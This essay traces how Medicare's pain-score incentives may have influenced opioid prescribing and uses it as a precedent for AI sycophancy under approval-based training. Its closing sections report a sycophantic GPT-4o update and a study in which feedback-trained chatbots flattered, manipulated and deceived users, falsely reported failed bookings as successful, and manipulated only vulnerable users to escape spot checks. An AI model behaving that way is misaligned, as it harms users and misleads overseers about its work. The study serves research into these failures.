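# Patient satisfaction scores and opioid prescribing as a precedent for AI sycophancy

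## How patients' ratings of pain care came to affect hospital pay

In the late 1990s, American hospitals began routinely measuring patients' pain, and in 2012 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, began basing part of hospitals' pay on how patients rated their care. Many doctors believed that the ratings rewarded them for giving patients what they asked for, including opioids, morphine-like painkillers such as oxycodone and hydrocodone that can cause addiction and fatal overdose. Chatbots trained on their users' approval may fail in the same way, by agreeing with users, flattering them or giving in to them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy.

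Both cases involve a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is actually wanted. A medical chart doesn't show whether pain care was good, so Medicare counted the patients who reported that their pain was always under control. Such a count may track good care well enough when no rewards depend on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once governments use them for control. In its general form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people gain by raising it. Pain ratings are suspected of failing in this way because a doctor can earn a better rating by treating the pain well or by writing the prescription the patient came for, and the prescription takes less time.

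### The fifth vital sign

*At a Crossroads*, a review of American opioid policy, reports that in the 1980s and 1990s doctors began to ask why they used opioids for cancer pain but not for other chronic pain, and critics said hospitals and drug regulations kept patients from getting proper relief. In 1996 James Campbell of the American Pain Society, a professional body, proposed that staff treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" and check it as regularly as pulse, blood pressure, temperature and breathing rate. ACP Hospitalist (2014) quotes the argument that patients would have a much better chance of proper treatment if staff assessed pain "with the same zeal" as other vital signs.

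Nurses can measure the other four vital signs themselves, but only the patient can supply a pain score. *Pain as the fifth vital sign*, a study of how hospitals record pain, notes that the campaign expected clinicians to accept the patient's report and act on it.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, adopted the idea of pain as a "fifth vital sign" within a few years. *Dismantling the opioid crisis* (2019) dates this to 1999, while *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis* dates the agency's pain strategy to 1998. Staff had to ask patients to rate their pain on a numerical scale and record the answer. *U.S. Military veterans* also describes drug companies using the "fifth vital sign" as a rationale for marketing opioids aggressively.

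The Joint Commission, the nonprofit body that accredits most American hospitals, then added new pain standards to its accreditation manuals in 2000 and planned to score compliance from 2001. Hospitals commonly rely on its accreditation to bill Medicare, so they have a stronger reason to follow its standards than a professional society's slogan. *Joint Commission sets new pain agenda* (2000) announced the standards to hospital staff and quoted a nurse who understood them as a duty to "assess pain in every patient we care for".

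There is still disagreement over how far the commission promoted the slogan or the drugs. Its executive vice president, David Baker, replied to critics in April 2016 that the standards "do not require the use of drugs to manage a patient's pain", as the American Hospital Association, or AHA (2016), reported. He also denied that the commission had ever endorsed pain as a vital sign. Pain News Network's *Joint Commission Defends Hospital Pain Standards* reports his explanation that it had mentioned the phrase only when giving examples of what some organizations were doing. A critic in Physician's Weekly's *The Opioid Epidemic* responded by quoting guidance that called it useful, in some settings, to recheck pain whenever vital signs were taken, which the critic read as a strong recommendation. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *7 things to know about the history of The Joint Commission*,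 the phrase was no longer in the accreditation manual by 2004.

Baker is right about the text of the standards. But once a nurse had written "8 out of 10" in a chart, somebody had to respond, and in 2001 the drug industry was telling doctors to respond with opioids. *The rising tide of opioid use and abuse*, an article for anesthesiologists, reports that some of the commission's own educational material was funded by the industry or written by people on a drug company's payroll. A better argument in the commission's defense is that opioid prescriptions had been rising for at least ten years before 2001, as the *Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons* (2019) points out.

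### From survey to payment

Patients began rating their hospitals for Medicare in 2006, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, launched the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS). This is Medicare's standard survey of discharged hospital patients, and hospitals' participation was voluntary at first. From July 2007, hospitals had to submit results to receive their full yearly payment increase, according to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2022). CMS began publishing each hospital's scores in March 2008. Poor scores could then hurt a hospital's reputation, but scores did not affect what Medicare paid until October 2012, when CMS began counting them in payments for patients discharged from that month onward.

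The survey goes to a random sample of adults who spent at least one night in the hospital, starting between two days and six weeks after they go home. According to a webinar by two CMS officials, *The HCAHPS Survey, Pain Management, and Opioid Misuse. The CMS Perspective* (Tefera and Lehrman, 2016), patients first said whether they had needed medicine for pain. Patients who said yes then answered two scored questions. One was "During this hospital stay, how often was your pain well controlled?" The other was about how often the staff did "everything they could to help you with your pain". Patients could answer never, sometimes, usually or always. The payment formula counts only the most positive answer, so "usually" earned a hospital no more credit than "never" (CMS, *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP*, 2024).

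The money moved through Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, a program that the Affordable Care Act of 2010 created. Medicare withholds a small percentage of each participating hospital's base payments for inpatient stays, pools it, and hands it back according to a total score for quality. The shares changed from year to year. In fiscal 2013, the first year, Medicare withheld 1% and HCAHPS made up 30% of the total score, as Wheeler-Bunch (2016), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2017 Percentage Payment Summary Report (PPSR) Overview*, told hospitals. By fiscal 2017 the figures were 2% and 25%. For a hospital with $50 million in base payments, the sum for 2017 runs like this:

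| Fiscal 2017 | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare base payments | | $50,000,000 |
| Withheld by Medicare | 2% | $1,000,000 |
| Part that rests on HCAHPS | 25% | $250,000 |
| Part that rests on pain | 10 of 100 points | $25,000 |

On the 2013 shares, the last figure would be $15,000.

The hundred points consisted of up to ten for each of eight topics, including pain care, and up to twenty for "consistency". On each topic, a hospital earned points for how it compared with other hospitals or for how much it had improved, whichever gave more. Points for comparison began at the national median, and a hospital that matched the average of the top tenth earned all ten. The consistency points depended only on the hospital's weakest topic, with all twenty awarded if that topic reached the median, so a hospital that scored worst on pain care had a second reason to improve it.

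The table also leaves out how the pool worked. Hospitals could win back more than they had put in. CMS (2016) reported that the best performer in fiscal 2017 would have a net gain of slightly more than 4% after the 2% withholding, or about three dollars back for each dollar withheld. Because payment rose linearly with the total score, every point was worth at least three times what the simple sum suggests. The ten points for pain come to about $75,000 for the example hospital. In an extreme case, a hospital with the country's lowest pain score and everything else above the median could gain all thirty points, worth about $225,000, by raising its pain score to the highest in the country. Even that is less than half a percent of its Medicare base payments, and the money would arrive late, because the surveys used to set fiscal 2017 payments covered patients treated in 2015.

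### Scores for a hospital and scores for a doctor

A doctor on the wards would hardly notice any of these sums. HCAHPS averages at least a hundred completed surveys across the whole hospital, and its questions are about "the hospital staff" rather than any individual.

Press Ganey is a company that sells hospitals and clinics its own patient satisfaction surveys, which are separate from HCAHPS. It was quick to connect them with the pain campaign. In *Pain management*, two of its employees, Lanser and Gesell, introduced the Joint Commission's standards to hospital managers and promised in a heading that Press Ganey would assess how well they did. The company's surveys reach people whom HCAHPS leaves out, such as emergency patients who go home the same day. Such a patient may have seen a single doctor once and been refused a drug. Employers could break the results down by doctor and use them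 to set bonuses or decide whom to keep. With only a handful of replies per doctor, two or three angry patients could drag down a doctor's average.

One person who wrote in to the CMS webinar made the same distinction, in a comment that Tefera and Lehrman published with their answers. The commenter wasn't concerned about pain scores for admitted patients, because those patients had an acute reason to be there. The "HUGE concern" was people seeking opioids in the emergency department, who would be dissatisfied with proper treatment.

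### The charge and Medicare's answer

Anna Lembke, a psychiatrist at Stanford, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012 that doctors kept prescribing opioids to patients they knew to be misusing them, in part because refusing could lead to a poor satisfaction rating. In April 2016 Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing, a doctors' campaign group, led petitions that asked CMS to drop the pain questions and the Joint Commission to revise its standards. The AHA (2016), which lobbies for hospitals, urged CMS to suspend the pain questions from the payment formula while it investigated whether they created pressure to prescribe. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) endorsed legislation with the same aim. An emergency physician with forty years' experience told the webinar's speakers that CMS was "right at the epicenter of this problem".

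Tefera and Lehrman gave several replies, some better than others. They stressed that the survey never mentions opioids or recommends any method of pain relief. But a listener had already pointed out that doctors who know scores affect payment may prescribe to please the patient, whatever the wording. The officials answered that patients expect relief rather than a particular drug and seldom dictate the treatment, which many emergency doctors would dispute. In any case, a proxy measure can reward a shortcut, such as prescribing opioids, without mentioning it.

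The officials' argument about money was stronger. They multiplied one eighth (pain's share of the eight topics, ignoring consistency points) by 25% and by the 1.75% that Medicare withheld in fiscal 2016, and got 0.055% of a hospital's base payments. This calculation leaves out the chance that a hospital could earn back more than Medicare withheld, but including it still gives a small number.

They argued that opioid sales and overdose deaths had climbed steeply before HCAHPS existed. This means the survey didn't start the epidemic, but it could still have contributed after the ratings became public and later affected hospital pay. The ratings don't settle the question either. The share of patients who reported that their pain was always well controlled rose from 67% in the first published results to 71% in those of December 2015, but either better care or freer prescribing would produce a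 rise like that.

The officials came closest to agreeing with their critics on the treatment of individual doctors. CMS had not designed or tested HCAHPS to compare doctors and strongly opposed using it that way. But hospitals hold their own survey data, and Lehrman supposed that some were using internal records to link patients' answers to particular staff. The officials conceded that CMS could discourage this but not prevent it. A hospital that did this would be holding one doctor responsible for scores that had a negligible effect on its own budget. CMS knew of no empirical evidence that doctors prescribed opioids to inpatients to get better pain scores, or that patients who received opioids rated their stay more highly.

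### The retreat

In November 2016, CMS (2016) removed pain from the payment formula beginning with fiscal 2018 "to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians may feel to overprescribe medications", but maintained in the same passage that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect". Pain had by then counted toward five years of payments, and the scores remained public after the change.

From 2018, CMS instead asked patients who had been in pain how often staff talked with them about how much pain they had, and how often about how to treat it. A doctor could now score well by discussing pain with a patient, even when refusing to prescribe opioids. CMS's *Development of a New Communication About Pain Composite Measure* (2017) describes the trial behind the change, in 51 hospitals. Answers to the new questions correlated only moderately with answers to the old one about pain control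 (0.39 and 0.42, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), so the new measure captured something different. CMS also tested a question on whether staff explained the side effects of pain medicine. Of all the candidates, this was the most relevant to the danger of opioids, but CMS left it out because the answers fitted poorly with those to the other two.

The new questions lasted less than two years. Congress required their removal in the SUPPORT Act of 2018, a law on opioid addiction. In its *HCAHPS Update Training* (2019), CMS told hospitals to stop using them for patients discharged on or after October 1, 2019, and strongly recommended that hospitals not add pain questions of their own. CMS said in a filing that it removed the questions to comply with the law and to avoid "any potential unintended consequences".

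CMS has not put pain control back into HCAHPS. It revised the survey in January 2025, and CMS's *What's New* (2026), which runs to late November 2026, records no change to the questions since. The 32 items cover topics such as communication with nurses and doctors, rest, cleanliness, and information about medicines and symptoms. Pain control is also missing from the topics that CMS has listed for hospital payment through fiscal 2030.

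## Whether the ratings raised opioid prescribing

The ratings could have raised prescribing only if opioids earned better ratings, or doctors believed they did, and doctors with something to gain prescribed more as a result. The timing would also have to match the rise in American prescribing, which had other possible causes. Researchers have mostly studied these conditions separately. They have the most data on patients admitted to hospitals, but the doctors who complained most strongly worked in emergency rooms.

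### Do opioids earn better ratings?

In 2017 Jay Lee, a surgical resident at the University of Michigan, and several colleagues compared 47 Michigan hospitals, using records of 31,481 patients who had surgery there between 2012 and 2014. They ranked the hospitals by how much opioid medication patients collected from pharmacies in the 30 days after going home. To add up different drugs, researchers convert each dose into morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine with the same strength. A 5 mg oxycodone tablet counts as 7.5 MME. Patients averaged less than 356 MME at the lowest-prescribing fifth of hospitals and more than 465 at the highest, according to AJMC's *HCAHPS pain scores not associated with opioid prescribing after surgery*. The difference is equivalent to at least 14 of those tablets. But The Hospitalist reported that 69.5% of patients in the lowest fifth and 69.1%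 in the highest said their pain was always well controlled. Adjusting for patients' other illnesses and earlier opioid use made no difference.

These figures are evidence against the claim that the ratings raised prescribing, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. HCAHPS asks about pain during the hospital stay, while Lee's team counted drugs that patients took afterwards. Some patients will have had those drugs in mind when they answered the survey, but the drugs can't have relieved the pain they were rating. The comparison also had only nine hospitals in each group, so heavier prescribing could have raised scores by two or three points without Lee's team detecting it. That would be a large effect compared with the four-point rise in the national score.

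Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) examined 623,957 hospital stays, enough to detect a small effect. The stays were in 2011, by Medicare patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous 60 days. About 15% filled one within a week of going home. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of hospitals on pain scores was associated with a rise of 0.89 percentage points in that share, or about nine more patients per thousand. That is small compared with the overall variation among hospitals, the middle half of which ranged from 12.3% to 17.4%. The association may also have nothing to do with efforts to raise scores, since staff who take pain seriously may both prescribe more opioids and relieve pain better.

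Mazurenko, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) compared individual patients, using 17,691 survey responses from nonsurgical patients in an 11-hospital Midwestern system. They matched patients who had received opioids during their stay with similar patients who had not, and found no overall difference in ratings between the two groups. Among patients with moderate pain, those who received opioids rated their pain control lower, by 4.5 percentage points. The drugs may not have worked well for them, but it's more likely that doctors gave opioids to the patients in the most pain and that the matching didn't fully account for this. If so, opioids could have raised ratings even though the overall comparison showed no difference.

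The same doubt applies to *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge*, which followed 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries. Median satisfaction with pain treatment was 90 out of 100 with or without opioids, even though patients who went home with opioids spent more time in severe pain. This could mean that opioids don't raise satisfaction, or that they kept up the satisfaction of people in worse pain.

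Opioids may also have raised ratings on questions that weren't about pain. *Inpatient Opioid Receipt and Care Experiences for Vaginal Delivery* (2022) covered 5,259 hospital births. It found no difference in pain ratings between women who received opioids and those who didn't, but women who received them were 5 percentage points more likely to give the hospital 10 out of 10 overall. The overall rating also affected payments to hospitals. However, it was the only one of four ratings that differed significantly, and attentive staff may have been both more likely to give opioids and more likely to earn high ratings.

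Studies of patients outside hospitals give more support to the doctors' view. *Satisfaction with Health Care Among Prescription Opioid Recipients* (Jerant, Agnoli and Franks, 2020) used a national survey of 69,985 adults. Its satisfaction scale covered how well doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and made time, plus an overall rating of the year's care, but did not mention pain. The table gives the share of each group whose satisfaction fell in the top quarter, before and after adjustment for physical and mental health. Both columns are adjusted for age, income and other background differences.

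| Opioid prescriptions in the year | Before adjusting for health | After adjusting for health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 25.2% |
| 1 to 5 | 22.9% | 25.3% |
| 6 or more | 20.0% | 32.2% |

Before the adjustment, people with many opioid prescriptions look the least satisfied, because sick people are less happy with their care. After it, they look the most satisfied. Jerant and colleagues also cite two studies of adults with musculoskeletal conditions, such as arthritis, in which opioid recipients were also more satisfied after adjustment.

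The advantage appears only among people with six or more prescriptions, most of whom were probably long-term users. The drugs may have made them more satisfied, but long-term users have also had time to leave doctors who refused to prescribe opioids. Jerant and colleagues also suggest that patients who are confident with doctors may be better at getting both opioids and care they like.

Most of these comparisons leave out the situation doctors complained about, in which a patient asks for opioids and the doctor refuses. Jerant led a study of such refusals, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018, among patients of family doctors at a single California health center. Patients whose doctor refused a request for pain medicine rated the doctor about 11 percentile points lower than patients whose doctor agreed. The difference was about 20 points for refusals of a referral or some other new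 drug. So refusals seem to hurt ratings, but the effect was not specific to opioids.

### What happened when hospitals cut back

If opioid prescribing raised satisfaction ratings, reducing it should have lowered them. In October 2018 a New York hospital system limited prescriptions after hip arthroscopy, keyhole surgery on the hip, to 20 tablets. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy Do Not Change Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) reports that the average prescription fell from 250 MME to 109, or from about 33 oxycodone tablets to 14 or 15. Patients' average rating of their pain control on the Press Ganey survey went from 4.78 to 4.76 out of 5. But only 25 patients answered after the change, compared with 88 before it. The researchers calculated that they needed about that many to detect a drop of a third of a point, so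 they could easily have missed a smaller one.

A much larger effort in Michigan had the same result. OR Manager reported that surgical teams at 43 hospitals cut the average prescription for nine common operations from 26 pills to 18, and that ratings of pain and satisfaction did not change. Patients took only about half of the pills they received, both before and after the cut. Surgeons were mostly removing pills that patients would not have taken, so few patients would notice the change or rate a hospital lower because of it.

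A campaign at a Maryland health system cut opioids per visit by 58% overall and by 49% in the emergency department (Meisenberg, Grover and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of Opioid Prescribing Practices Before and After Implementation of a Health System Intervention*). The share of emergency patients who rated their satisfaction with pain management at 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 52% to 61%.

This is the best evidence that an emergency department can prescribe far fewer opioids and keep its ratings. But the study had no comparison hospital. The campaign also warned the public about opioids through local radio, television and newspapers, and it gave emergency doctors a shared standard to cite when they refused. A doctor who refused alone, while colleagues still prescribed, would have neither the publicity nor the shared standard to help.

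### Did rewards change what doctors did?

The studies of patients can't settle whether rewards changed prescribing, because doctors who wrongly believed that opioids raised their ratings could still have prescribed more of them. In a survey of emergency physicians that Bloom and colleagues cite, half thought opioids made patients more satisfied, and roughly 30% thought they improved survey scores.

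Evaluations of Medicare's payment program have reached different results. Andrew Ryan and colleagues, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017, compared hospitals in the program with small rural hospitals that Medicare exempts, and found that patient experience did not improve significantly more in the participating hospitals. A 2021 study in the *Journal of Public Policy & Marketing* found that one survey measure, pain management, did improve under the program. Both findings could be right, since a combined score can hide a gain on one topic. But testing many topics separately also raises the chance of finding a gain by luck.

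Even a real improvement in pain scores could come from better care, such as nurses answering calls faster, giving medicines on schedule or warning patients how much an operation will hurt. If heavier prescribing didn't go with better scores, as the Michigan comparison indicates, opioids are a doubtful explanation.

Chen (2018), in *User-Generated Physician Ratings*, studied prescribing itself, though with ratings from Yelp, a public review website. Chen used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group. The exposed group was primary care doctors first rated on Yelp between 2009 and 2015, and the comparison group was doctors first rated in 2016 or 2017, after the period studied. Chen followed only Medicare patients who had been seeing the doctor before the first rating, so that new patients drawn in by the reviews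 couldn't distort the result.

After a doctor's first rating, spending on lab tests and imaging rose by about $2 per visit, or 1.1%, relative to the comparison group. Opioid spending, emergency visits and patients' general health did not detectably change. Doctors with a public rating may therefore have tried to please patients by ordering a few extra tests, but not by prescribing more opioids, which would have been more dangerous.

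Chen calls this evidence suggestive because it assumes that the date of a doctor's first rating was unrelated to changes already under way in the doctor's practice. Total spending is also a weak measure, because many opioids are cheap generics and a doctor could prescribe many more pills without changing it much. And a bad Yelp review is a milder threat than an employer who bases bonuses on survey scores.

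Torabi, Bourn and colleagues (2019), in *American Society of Plastic Surgeons Member Post-Operative Opioid Prescribing Patterns*, found no significant difference in opioid prescribing between surgeons whose pay depended on satisfaction scores and those whose pay did not. This tells us little, because only 12% of the surgeons they contacted replied, pay depended on scores for only about 26 of them, and nearly all of the respondents prescribed opioids after surgery anyway. More interestingly, 76% felt no pressure to change their prescribing and another 22% felt pressure to reduce it, so almost none felt pressure to prescribe more. But many of these surgeons do cosmetic work for patients who pay for themselves, which is very different from emergency care.

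### Timing and rival causes

American opioid use had peaked, or was about to, when Medicare started paying for pain scores. *Trends in Prescription Analgesic Use Among Adults With Musculoskeletal Conditions in the United States* puts the peak at 782 MME per person in 2010, falling to 640 in 2015 and 513 in 2017. Meisenberg and colleagues date the peak in retail prescribing to 2012, after a rise that began in the early 1990s. Medicare made the first payments in October 2012, based on surveys of patients treated from July 2011. Hospitals had little financial reason to raise their pain scores before then, and prescribing was falling for most of the time that they did.

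The payments could still have slowed the fall. The yearly drop in MME per person more than doubled after 2015, the last year of patient surveys in which pain counted toward pay, but other changes could also explain this. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told doctors to be more cautious with opioids for chronic pain, and New York limited prescriptions for acute pain to seven days. The incentive also had no clear end date, because hospitals expected the 2016 pain scores to count until they learned otherwise that November. National totals therefore can't isolate the effect of removing the incentive.

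Timing is a weaker argument against commercial surveys such as Press Ganey's, which hospitals were using well before Medicare's payments began, but drug marketing explains the rise in prescribing better than these surveys do. Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, in 1996. At the time, five states (California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas) required doctors to write such prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy for the state. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Abby Alpert and colleagues used Purdue's internal documents to show that the company saw the forms as an obstacle to sales, and they found signs that it marketed less in those states.

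In the years after the launch, OxyContin distribution in the triplicate states was about half that elsewhere. Overdose deaths also grew more slowly there, and the gap lasted long after the states had abandoned the forms. Satisfaction surveys can't easily account for this pattern, because hospitals in Texas and New York used them too. The comparison shows that a large part of the epidemic followed the marketing, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from ratings across all the states.

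The "fifth vital sign" campaign may also have raised opioid prescribing, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the marketing that borrowed its slogan. Recording pain scores may have done little by itself. Richard Mularski and colleagues (2006) reviewed 300 visits to a Veterans' outpatient clinic before staff began recording pain scores and 300 afterwards, and found no improvement in how doctors managed pain. Of the 79 patients who reported substantial pain, about half received no new treatment for it at that visit. The study covered only one clinic, however, and the campaign may have changed doctors' attitudes in ways that a chart review would miss.

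### The pressure doctors described

Doctors' own accounts are the strongest evidence against the ratings. In a survey of 155 doctors that Aleksandra Zgierska and colleagues published in 2014, almost half believed that pressure for better scores led to inappropriate care, including unnecessary opioids and antibiotics. In *Clinical perspectives on hospitals' role in the opioid epidemic*, an interview study, several hospital clinicians blamed inappropriate opioid use on Medicare's payment policy and the idea of pain as the "fifth vital sign".

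Such accounts are weaker evidence than prescribing records. Doctors with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey about satisfaction scores, and a doctor who regrets past prescriptions has a reason to blame the system. Doctors also felt pressure from drug companies, short appointments and the pain campaign all at once, so they can't be sure which one led them to prescribe. Some misjudged the incentive. One hospital doctor in the interviews believed that a hospital "does not get paid" if it fails on pain control, though little money was at stake.

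However, a doctor who mistakenly thinks the hospital's income depends on pain scores may still prescribe more opioids to raise them. Doctors also know why they wrote a particular prescription, which the records don't show.

Medicare's payments did not cause the rise in opioid prescribing, since the rise came first. They may have increased prescribing to hospital patients afterwards, but the evidence for this is weak. There is better support for the complaint from emergency rooms and clinics that doctors whose employers watch their individual ratings sometimes prescribe opioids to patients who want them, to avoid a bad review. Refusing appears to lower ratings, and many doctors say the pressure affected care. To find out how many prescriptions this pressure produced, researchers would need employers' records of when they began tying pay or jobs to each doctor's scores, along with records of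 what those doctors prescribed before and after.

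## How training on approval makes chatbots agree with users

Doctors had to guess whether an opioid prescription would raise their ratings, whereas chatbot developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what people liked. Researchers can describe that adjustment with a formula. They can also run the experiment that the opioid studies lacked, by training a model on approval and comparing it with the original.

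### From comparisons to a chatbot

Chatbots run on language models, which first learn to predict text from a large collection of writing. Developers then train the models on examples of good answers, and many follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

In RLHF, people read two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They train it so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will choose one over the other. In the standard version, people choose each answer half the time if the scores are equal, and they choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time if its score is 0.5 higher.

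The chatbot then answers a large set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates people's judgment, so a chatbot trained too hard for high scores can start giving odd answers that score well but that people don't like. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the chatbot's answers become less like those it would have given before this stage of training.

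Truth affects training only through the raters' choices. The reward model learns to score false claims lower when raters notice and reject them, and to score agreement higher when raters prefer answers that agree with the user.

### When training raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this training does when a user holds a false belief. Agreement with the belief rises if agreeing answers tend to earn a higher reward than corrections. When the training pressure is small, the size of the change is roughly:

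change in agreement rate ≈ β × Cov(A, r)

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and r is the answer's score from the reward model. Cov(A, r) is their covariance over the answers the model might have given before RLHF, and it is positive when agreeing answers tend to score higher. The symbol β is the strength of the training pressure. A larger β gives more weight to reward and less to the penalty for drifting.

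The approximation becomes less accurate under stronger pressure, but an exact rule also exists. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model agrees with some false belief 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1.0 and correction 0.5. At β = 1, agreement gets a weight of 0.3 × e^1.0, or 0.815, and correction gets 0.7 × e^0.5, or 1.154, so the model now agrees 41% of the time. The table adds a higher pressure and two other sets of scores.

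| Pressure | Agreement scores 0.5 more | Equal scores | Correction scores 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 41% | 30% | 21% |
| β = 4 | 76% | 30% | 5% |

If raters chose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the reward model would learn to give it a lead of 0.5. So a mild preference among raters can produce a chatbot that agrees with a falsehood three times out of four. In the last column, the same training makes the model more truthful because the raters preferred corrections.

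The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that was nearly certain of the facts and agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% at β = 4. This kind of training changes the probabilities of answers the model might already have given, so it has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses a belief.

Average scores can also mislead. Suppose that corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 3. Agreement has the lower average, 0.3, so the small-pressure formula predicts that it will fall from 30% to about 26%. It rises to 43% under the exact rule at β = 1, because the exponential gives the rare high score so much weight. Developers who check only whether their reward model scores truthful answers higher on average could miss this increase.

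Shapira and colleagues then measured how often existing reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from public tests and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each question they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

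These reward models therefore favored truthful answers on most questions, so the result doesn't mean that RLHF makes a chatbot more sycophantic about everything. But the score gap predicted behavior. The researchers had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a simple substitute for training. As they increased the number of answers, the top-scoring one endorsed the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. A model that had gone through full RLHF also endorsed more mistakes than the version before RLHF. The formula assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect training, which developers can only approximate.

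Developers could subtract just enough reward from agreeing answers to cancel their advantage, which is 0.5 in the example. By the same mathematics, the rate would then stay at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this is the smallest change that stops the increase, but they did not train a model with it. The correction also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs. Users often only hint at what they believe, and training may steer the model toward answers that the detector misclassifies.

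### Do people prefer agreement?

The formula does not show whether human raters favor agreement. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbots, examined this in 2023 using people's comparisons of chatbot answers. After the researchers accounted for truthfulness and other qualities, people were still more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to prefer a truthful answer.

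In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng and colleagues studied personal advice, where there is often no fact to check. They compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the humans did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum where readers judge who was at fault in a quarrel. When readers had found the poster at fault, the models still sided with the poster about half the time.

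In the experiments that followed, people discussed personal conflicts with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Participants judged the two models equally objective, which helps explain the preference, because they seem to have mistaken the flattery for a fair assessment.

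This evidence is clearer than anything in the opioid studies, where patients who received the drugs often rated their care no higher than those who didn't. Cheng's team assigned people to the two models at random, which rules out the kind of group differences that could distort the opioid comparisons, such as sicker patients or more attentive staff. The experiments show what approval feedback would reward, but they don't show how much of the 11 models' behavior came from it.

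Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, since people tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. A paid rater judging someone else's conversation may not share that person's mistaken beliefs. The researchers call this a conjecture and did not test it, but it would apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, where the rater is always the user.

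### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began using those buttons in a new way in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The rollout started on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Within days, OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. A longer account from May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The developers choose how much weight each signal gets.

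The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

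That account fits the formula well, but OpenAI offered it as an early assessment. Several things had changed at once, and neither post reports a trial that removed only the thumbs data. The evidence that approval feedback caused this failure is therefore the judgment of the people who ran the training, who knew far more about it than outsiders did.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard evaluations, which cover skills such as mathematics and coding as well as chat and personality, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. The small share of users who received the new model in a trial seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

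The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. The warning came from expert testers who spent time talking with the model. Some said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favorable user data more weight than its staff's vague unease.

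By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and to let behavior problems block a release even when the measurements looked good.

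### Training on feedback alone

Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested cause and effect more cleanly in work presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They further trained existing chatbots on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in conversations that included therapy-style chats, requests for advice and help with bookings. Because the researchers controlled the feedback, they could attribute the changes in behavior to it.

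The models learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a simulated user recovering from addiction to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. Booking assistants learned to report failed bookings as successful, because users gave their ratings before finding out.

In another version, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognize these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. Average ratings or a spot check of ordinary conversations would reveal little of this manipulation. Standard sycophancy tests often missed it too.

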